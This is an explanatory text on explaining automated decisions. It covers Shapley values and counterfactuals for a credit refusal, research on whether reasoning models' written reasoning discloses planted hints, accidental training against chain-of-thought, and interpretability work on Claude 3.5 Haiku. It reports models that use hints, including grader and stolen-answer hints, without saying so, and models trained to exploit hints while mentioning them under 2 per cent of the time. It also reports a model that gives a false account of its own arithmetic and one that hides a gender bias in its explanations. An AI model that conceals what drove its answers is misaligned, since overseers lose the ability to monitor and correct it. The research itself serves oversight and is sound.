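where n is the number of facts, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the number of extra points lost when fact i joins the set. The first is a weight. If the facts are added one at a time in a random order, it is the probability that exactly the facts in S come before i. With three facts, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two.

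For the recent move, the calculation goes as follows.

| Facts already present | Extra points lost through the move | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Late bill | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Short history | 40 | 1/6 | 6⅔ |
| Late bill and short history | 40 | 1/3 | 13⅓ |

The products add up to 20. The short history also gets 20, since it enters the formula in the same way. The late bill takes off 30 points whatever else is present, so its value is 30, and the three values add up to the 70 points lost. By this measure the late bill mattered most, although correcting it alone would not have got Anna the contract.

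### Why two correct explanations can disagree

The two methods measure different things about the same scorecard. The counterfactual starts from Anna's actual file, in which her history is short and the move therefore takes off the full 40 points. The Shapley value averages this loss with the loss in other cases, such as that of an applicant who has a long history and loses no points for moving. It also doesn't depend on the pass mark. If the lender lowered the mark to 55, removing the late bill would get Anna accepted, but her Shapley values would still be 30, 20 and 20.

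The attributions depend on which applicant the lender compares Anna with. Suppose he has also moved recently but has nothing else against him. He too scores 100. Because both have moved, the move's value drops to 0, while the late bill stays at 30 and the short history rises to 40. The lender now ranks a different factor first, though the scorecard hasn't changed and the arithmetic is correct. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the company states its comparison.

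Anna can't work out from an attribution alone what she would have to change, because identical attributions are compatible with opposite answers to that question. A second scorecard, without an interaction, takes off 30 points for the late bill and 20 for each of the other facts. Anna again scores 30, and her Shapley values against an applicant with none of these facts are again 30, 20 and 20. On this scorecard, however, removing the move would bring her only to 50, and no single change would get her accepted.

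Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the whole difference to be explained, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. Shapley values have both properties. For sufficiently flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, a user relying on such attributions can do no better than guessing how the output would respond to a change in an input. The theorems therefore undermine the inference from "this factor scored highest" to "changing this factor would help", though they do not show that attributions are useless for every model or purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and find that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs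 can then work better than a complex attribution method.

Counterfactuals have the opposite weakness, because each covers only one route to a different result. The lender could tell Anna about her short history but not the move, or the reverse. If one of those facts were her age or sex, the lender could avoid embarrassment by mentioning only the other. Neither statement would tell her about the late bill. If that entry were a mistake, she would not know to correct it, and another lender might refuse her because of it. The Court's requirement that people can understand which of their data a company used partly solves this problem, so the safest explanation for Anna would combine a list of the data with at least one counterfactual.

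### Whether the explanation must be faithful

The words "actually applied" exclude a reason invented afterwards, even a good one, as do the American credit rules quoted earlier. An explanation must therefore be faithful to satisfy the Court, but it need not be complete, since the Court rejected a list of every step as unintelligible.

The explanation probably need not describe a model's internals either. For Anna's scorecard, the formula is the whole procedure. If the lender used a neural network, it could find a true counterfactual by running the network on altered files, without knowing how the network combined the inputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that a statement of this kind may be sufficient. It did not discuss neural networks, and a later court could decide that their "principles" include more. Under the present text, however, it appears to be enough that an explanation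 accurately describes how outputs depend on inputs.

Some would go further and argue that a person contesting a decision needs reasons she can dispute more than a causal account. If the lender gave Anna a perfect record of every activation in its network, she could do very little with it. But she can object that she did not move last year, that moving home is a poor guide to whether people pay their bills, or that penalising it is unfair to people on short leases. A member of staff who accepts one of these objections can reverse the refusal without learning how the network arrived at it. This fits the Court's view that the right exists to let people challenge decisions. BEUC similarly wants explanations to help consumers recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it.

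But there is little use in contesting a reason that had no effect on the decision. Suppose the letter gives Anna's recent move as the reason for the refusal, but the network actually relied on a postcode closely associated with ethnic origin. Anna proves that the date of the move is wrong, the lender corrects it and runs the network again, and the result is still a refusal. The possible discrimination remains hidden. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors were used in a decision.

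For a reason to be contestable, there must therefore be some evidence that it affected the decision, though much less than a full account of the computation. A supervisory authority could test a stated reason by changing the corresponding entry in the file and recalculating the score. It should check the score as well as the verdict, because removing Anna's late bill raises her score from 30 to 60 but she is still refused. It should also vary data that the letter does not mention, such as the postcode. If a lender uses a language model to write its refusal letters, the authority would have to test the reasons in them in the same way.

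## Planted hints: whether written reasoning states the reasons

An authority that checks Anna's refusal letter has to guess which entries in her file mattered. Researchers who study written reasoning avoid this by supplying the reason themselves. They add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentions the hint.

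### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the test in four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the question only if the answer has changed to C.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

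The third step provides evidence about whether the hint changed the answer, because the two prompts differ only in the hint. If the answer stays at A, the hint may have had no effect, and there would then be no effect to include in the reasoning.

Some switches happen by chance, however. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models change their answers about 1 to 5 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to a hint, while the hints they studied caused switches in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases. A model that switched by chance has no hint to confess, so researchers correct for such cases. In simplified notation, the score that Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use is

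score = m / (α × s), with a maximum of 1

where s is the number of switches to the hinted answer, m is the number of those in which the reasoning names the hint, and α is the share of the switches that chance does not explain.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option on 160 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 32. If chance switches land equally often on every option, about 32/2, or 16, of the 160 switches to the hinted option would have happened anyway. So α is 144/160, or 0.9. The reasoning mentions the hint in 36 of the 160 cases, which gives a raw rate of 22.5 per cent and a corrected score of 36/144, or 25 per cent.

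The assumption of equal chances may be wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a model may rule out one or two options and guess among the rest. METR ran the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints to the correct answers, the test would have counted those 16 as switches caused by the hints. If chance accounted for 64 of the 160 switches in the example, α would be 0.6 and the score 37.5 per cent, even though the model had written the same text.

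*CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by starting from questions that the model answers correctly and hinting at a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an expert. Young recounts that the models' answers followed the biases, but their reasoning did not mention them.

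A model's explanation can also omit what influenced its answer when no hint was planted. Luo and colleagues reproduce an example in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It preferred the 26-year-old woman to the 54-year-old man in 74 per cent of trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70 per cent. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

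In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. Their study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space probably does not explain the omissions.

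In a study published in March 2026, Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models, using 498 exam questions and the same six categories of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The rate was 69.7 per cent over all 10,276 switches, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended heavily on the type of hint.

| Type of hint | What the model reads | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
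|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |
| Visual pattern | The hinted answer always comes first | Too few switches to compare |

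Models acknowledged hints that resembled cheating more often than hints that appealed to authority or to the models' own past answers. Young cites a related result by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint is therefore a poor predictor of how often it acknowledges another.

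DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39 per cent in the first study to 74.8 per cent in the second. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first study, and his judge counted more statements as acknowledgements. The overall rise from 25 or 39 per cent to nearly 70 therefore does not show that models have become more likely to disclose hints. In September 2026 Luo and colleagues reported much lower scores for two small recent models, 0.225 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.120 for Gemma-4-12B, when the hint was a stated preference for one of the answers.

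The choice of judge alone can change the result. Young had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, then scored the same texts with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three models for unclear cases. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7 per cent by the first method and 82.6 per cent by the second. For the professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. In a companion paper on the same texts, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. Figures from different studies are comparable only if the hints and the judge are the same.

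A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer to an exam question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Incomplete reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

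Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it leaves out a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites a factor that did not. The hint test detects only incompleteness, and researchers disagree about whether an incomplete explanation is unfaithful.

The disagreement matters because many researchers treat written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply to such criticism that any readable account of a model's computation must leave things out. They argue that failing to mention a hint does not prove the reasoning unfaithful, though they do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

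Zaman and Srivastava first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the cases as unfaithful. They then applied other measures to those cases. One measure replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. Another measure trains the model to forget a single reasoning step, then makes the same check.

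Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model's reports are incomplete rather than false. But if each attempt independently has a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. Someone who reads a single attempt still has only a 13 per cent chance of seeing the reason. For less conspicuous hints, the figure barely rose with more attempts, which they consider evidence against luck, but it would also stay flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

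Their better evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a question and a piece of reasoning. Then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

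indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

where "hinted reasoning" is the text that the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.45 when only the reasoning comes from the hinted run. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. With the professor's opinion as the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

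So the text helped to produce the answer and was not just a story added afterwards. But it may still have left out why the model argued for that answer. Suppose a model reads the professor's opinion and then writes three weak arguments for C, which lead it to choose C. The indirect effect through the arguments is large, but the reader never learns that the model would have argued for A without the professor's opinion.

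Deleting the reasoning has a similar limitation, because it shows that the text helps but not whether the model will follow it against the evidence. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had models write reasoning from an altered passage, such as one with a changed birthplace, and then gave them the original passage when they had to answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the original passage in 24 per cent of these conflicts when it continued its own reasoning, and in 78 per cent when it received the same reasoning in a fresh request. Yet when the passage and reasoning agreed, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both setups.

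Other researchers look for the omitted factors inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, deleted features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Deleting them lowered the probability of the answer, but the written reasoning did not always mention the concepts involved.

Luo and colleagues use a method that does not require a model to state all its reasons. A second model lists and removes the facts in the question that the first model's explanation does not cite as reasons. The first model then answers the shortened question. In the nurse example, the new answer cannot depend on gender if the second model has removed every trace of it. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between what influenced Qwen3.5-9B's answers and what its explanations cited as reasons rose from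 0.27 to 0.87. A lender could use the method to keep an unmentioned postcode out of a decision, but the method does not show what produced the original decision.

### When a model needs the written text

A model can use a professor's opinion without writing out any reasoning. METR argues that written reasoning should be more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. The three types of clue METR copied from Anthropic were so simple that every model it tested could get the answer from them immediately.

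METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, the model had to count the characters in a Latin sentence and add 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer was good evidence that it had used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue.

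This is a looser standard than Anthropic's. In METR's example, the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the reasoning includes the steps, although it gives a false account of where they came from. Someone watching for misuse of the clue would still notice something odd. When METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, o3 correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that had not.

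Those rates may be lower in ordinary use. METR had to instruct the models strongly to use the clues, and the runs without clues involved easier problems, which could have helped o3 tell the two groups apart. METR also expects simple influences, such as a protected characteristic affecting how a model reviews a CV, to leave little trace in the text, so written reasoning is better suited to detecting complicated plans than prejudice.

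Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, directly tested how much the written reasoning constrains the answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. If the final answer was wrong, the error had probably carried through. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model.

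| Questions | Accuracy without planted errors | Planted error leads to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kinds of error differed between school mathematics and the other sets, so Jia and Mu ran a further comparison. Numerical errors, which rarely mattered in school mathematics, led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases on harder arithmetic. The task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the type of error. The pattern was weaker in a model trained specifically to reason.

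Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning ranges from having little effect on the answer in easy tasks to constraining it in hard ones, which fits METR's argument. But when the text contains an error, a wrong final answer is clearer evidence of whether the model used the text than a right one. If the model writes 7 in place of 2 and still answers correctly, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read the error and corrected it without saying so. Errors are also easier to spot in easy problems, so part of the difference between easy and hard tasks may reflect how well the model catches mistakes. Even text that fully determines the answer can omit what led the model to write it.

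### Which cases a measure counts

Jia and Mu started only from questions that the model had answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show why this can distort a measure of faithfulness. They gave models arithmetic tasks, changed a step, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. A program could calculate the new answer exactly, so they could score every case, including those where the model's original answer was wrong.

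Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 tasks right. Its answer responds properly to the change in 40 of those 50 but in only 20 of the 50 that it got wrong. Over all tasks the rate is 60 per cent, while a researcher who keeps only the correct answers reports 80. Pan and Pan give the gap as

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the answer responds properly and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. The covariance, Cov(A, C), is the share of cases in which both are 1 minus the product of their separate shares. Here it is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.50 gives the gap of 0.20.

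In a run of 1,000 tasks with the model GLM-5.3, keeping only correct answers raised the measured rate by 7.4 percentage points. Pan and Pan found a positive gap for all four model deployments they tested. Differences in the number of arithmetic operations accounted for 42.8 per cent of the GLM-5.3 gap, and the rest is unexplained. The results come from artificial tasks, so the size of the distortion elsewhere is unknown. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between their measure of unfaithfulness and whether answers were right, so correctness is not a substitute for a faithfulness test either.

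Hint tests count only the cases where the model switches its answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76 per cent of cases, often without mentioning the hint. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a hint that had no effect is not a reason for the answer. But a hint can also make a model less sure without changing its answer, and the standard score misses this influence.

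### Why training on the reasoning weakens it as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, training doesn't directly reward or penalise the written reasoning. If the score also drops when the reasoning mentions a forbidden hint, the model can improve its score either by no longer using the hint or by still using it without mentioning it. The scorer cannot distinguish between the two, so training may encourage either.

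If training reduces how often a model mentions a hint but not how often it uses it, the absence of a mention becomes weaker evidence that the model did not use the hint. Suppose a model uses a forbidden hint in 20 of 100 runs and mentions it in 16 of those 20. Of the 84 runs without a mention, 4 involve the hint, or about 5 per cent. If training reduces the mentions to 2 and leaves the use unchanged, 18 of the 98 runs without a mention involve the hint, or about 18 per cent. A reader would see far fewer admissions and might conclude that the model had improved.

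Rewarding admissions may teach a model to mention hints that had no influence on its answer. But leaving the reasoning out of the score does not guarantee that a model will mention the hints it uses. Young reports that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned a high score but mentioning them earned nothing, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

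Developers can also expose the written reasoning to the scoring system by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a technical error that did this in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic disclosed the error, which also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes near the end of training. Redwood Research says the Mythos error significantly reduces its confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

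The scoring system may have ignored the reasoning in many of the 8 per cent of episodes where it was exposed, so that figure does not measure how much of the model's reasoning is false. Nobody has published a comparison with a copy of the model trained without the error. Ryan, one of the post's contributors, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause. He suspects that the models do not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, so that training on the answers also shapes the reasoning.

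Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring system receives, which would probably have caught the error. If 8 per cent of episodes are affected, the chance that none of the 100 shows the problem is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so a sample of that size would almost certainly have missed it. For rarer faults, Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in a run and checking whether the score changes, a test that a computer can repeat on many runs.

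## Adding 36 and 59: a model's method and its own account of it

A hint test can reveal that a model's written reasoning left out something that changed its answer, but not how the model computed that answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced part of the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add two two-digit numbers, and also asked the model how it had done the sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

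### Two paths to 95

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model outputs 95 without writing out any steps, so the whole calculation happens inside the network before the answer appears. Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths among the features active at the equals sign.

| Path | What the early features respond to | Lookup step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Numbers of roughly the right size | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
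| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The figures in the size path are labels for ranges, so they don't add up exactly. The two results together determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, also describes a path of intermediate precision.

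The method described here has no step that carries a one. The size path estimates the sum from the whole numbers, so "near 92" already includes the extra ten that a schoolchild gets by carrying. The answers alone would not show which method was used. Even a wrong answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from an estimate that was ten too low.

The lookup step resembles the table of one-digit sums that many people know by heart. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and before any lookup that total is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers:

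s(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

Here u(x) is the contribution of the first number, v(y) that of the second, and c is a constant. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same contributions. If both terms on the left are above zero, at least one on the right must be too, and the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore has to detect particular combinations first and group them by their sum afterwards.

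### What the model said it had done

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in ordinary words, told it to answer in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation too and found the same features, so the new wording had not changed the method.

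The reply fully justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it and see that 95 is right. It is partly right about how the model produced the last digit, because the model does combine the 6 with the 9. It is wrong about the tens digit, which came from an estimate that the reply leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. On their account, it learned to explain from texts in which people explain arithmetic, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted the weights to improve its output, and nothing required the explanation to match the method. This is plausible, but a single exchange can't confirm it or show that models never have access to their own methods. Researchers test for such access by planting a known concept inside a model and asking the model about it.

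The same reply could have been faithful if the model had written out its working before answering. The carried 1 might then have determined the tens digit, and researchers could check this by planting an error in the working, as Jia and Mu did.

### From neurons to sparse features

To find the two paths, the researchers first needed parts of the model that they could label. Many neurons, the individual units in the component of each layer that processes positions separately, are hard to label because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This property is called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

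A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. It rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. In a common form,

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

- h is the activation that the autoencoder has to reproduce, and ĥ is its reconstruction.
- z is the list of feature strengths, with zᵢ the strength of feature i. There are usually far more features than numbers in h.
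- W and b are the weights and constants that turn the activation into feature strengths.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength.
- D holds one direction for each feature, and d is a constant list added at the end.
- ‖h − ĥ‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ.
- λ sets how heavily training penalises active features.

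Training adjusts W, b, D and d to make the loss small over many activations. It also keeps each direction in D at length 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making the autoencoder any simpler.

Suppose one solution reproduces an activation perfectly with three features of strengths 2, 1 and 1, while another uses a single feature of strength 2.4 and leaves an error of 0.2. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 0.40 and 0.44, so the exact solution has the lower loss. Raising λ to 1 changes the losses to 4.0 and 2.6, which favors the single feature. The number of features in the final description therefore depends partly on the value of λ that the researchers choose.

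In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. The known failures they list include features that are never active, features that duplicate one another, and features that differ when training starts from a different random seed. Ameisen and colleagues ran into a related problem, feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve.

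### The replacement model and its graph

Tracing a calculation requires the links between points in the network, but a sparse autoencoder describes only what is present at one point. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a transcoder, which takes the input of a layer's neuron component and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The loss again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, summed over all layers.

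The researchers trained a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Substituting the transcoder for the original neuron components gives a replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted easily.

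The researchers then adjusted the copy, one prompt at a time, so that its output exactly matched the original's. They added error terms that supply whatever the transcoder missed, and fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values in the original. The error terms force the outputs to match, so the match isn't evidence that the copy and the original work in the same way.

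With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of the source feature s and w(s→t) is the weight of its connection to the target t. The contributions from all sources add up to the total input of t. If the feature for "ends in 5" received 4.0 from the lookup feature, 0.5 from other features and 1.5 from an error term, a quarter of its input would have no explanation.

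The resulting network, called an attribution graph, links features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs by these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the weak ones. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

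Labels for arithmetic features are unusually easy to check, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature was active. When they labelled features from ordinary text alone, they made mistakes, such as taking the feature for "6 plus 9" to be one for any sum ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as grounds for refusing a request, can't be checked against a complete set of cases in this way.

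### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value, which is a stronger change than deleting it, and recorded the effect on later features and the answer.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" made the last-digit path collapse but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

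The answer 98 does not rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a one, which would leave the tens digit at 9. Better evidence against carrying is that each path kept working when the other was damaged. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the result from the ones column, and the method needs no estimate of the whole sum.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a list of academic references, where the feature was active just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This supports the feature's label, because a mislabelled feature would be unlikely to produce exactly that change.

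### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition is therefore a favourable example, and the method cannot be expected to work as well on a decision to refuse a refund.

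Some failures come from the error terms. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent on a normalised scale. On one prompt, a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to anything in the request.

Other limitations come from holding attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. Their graph linked the answer "B" to a feature on the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also normally include only active features, so they miss cases where the important effect of one feature was to keep another inactive.

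The copy may also reach the same result as the original model by a different mechanism. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the directions of the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. The tests on the original were also coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and reported the layers where the effect was greatest. They also held attention fixed. The broad division into two paths is much better supported than any individual link.

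### Features or neurons

By late 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the second network was necessary. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition and could study neurons directly. Cammarata had helped to find some of that evidence. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

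Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this difficulty in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about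 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact still usually meant changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, adds measurements from a single model. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks, called experts, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Another model, given written descriptions of neurons, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. However, the passages were compared with random text, which is easier to tell apart from them than text on a neighbouring subject.

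A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and counted the neurons that 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a clear function, nobody can read that many per token, so researchers would still need to select and group them.

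Critics quoted in *Media Monitor* go further. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Neither remark contradicts the new measurements, since researchers can know what most parts of a model do without knowing how they work together.

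Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. As a possible compromise, neurons would then be good units for the calculations within a layer, but interpreting the list would still require something like a sparse autoencoder.

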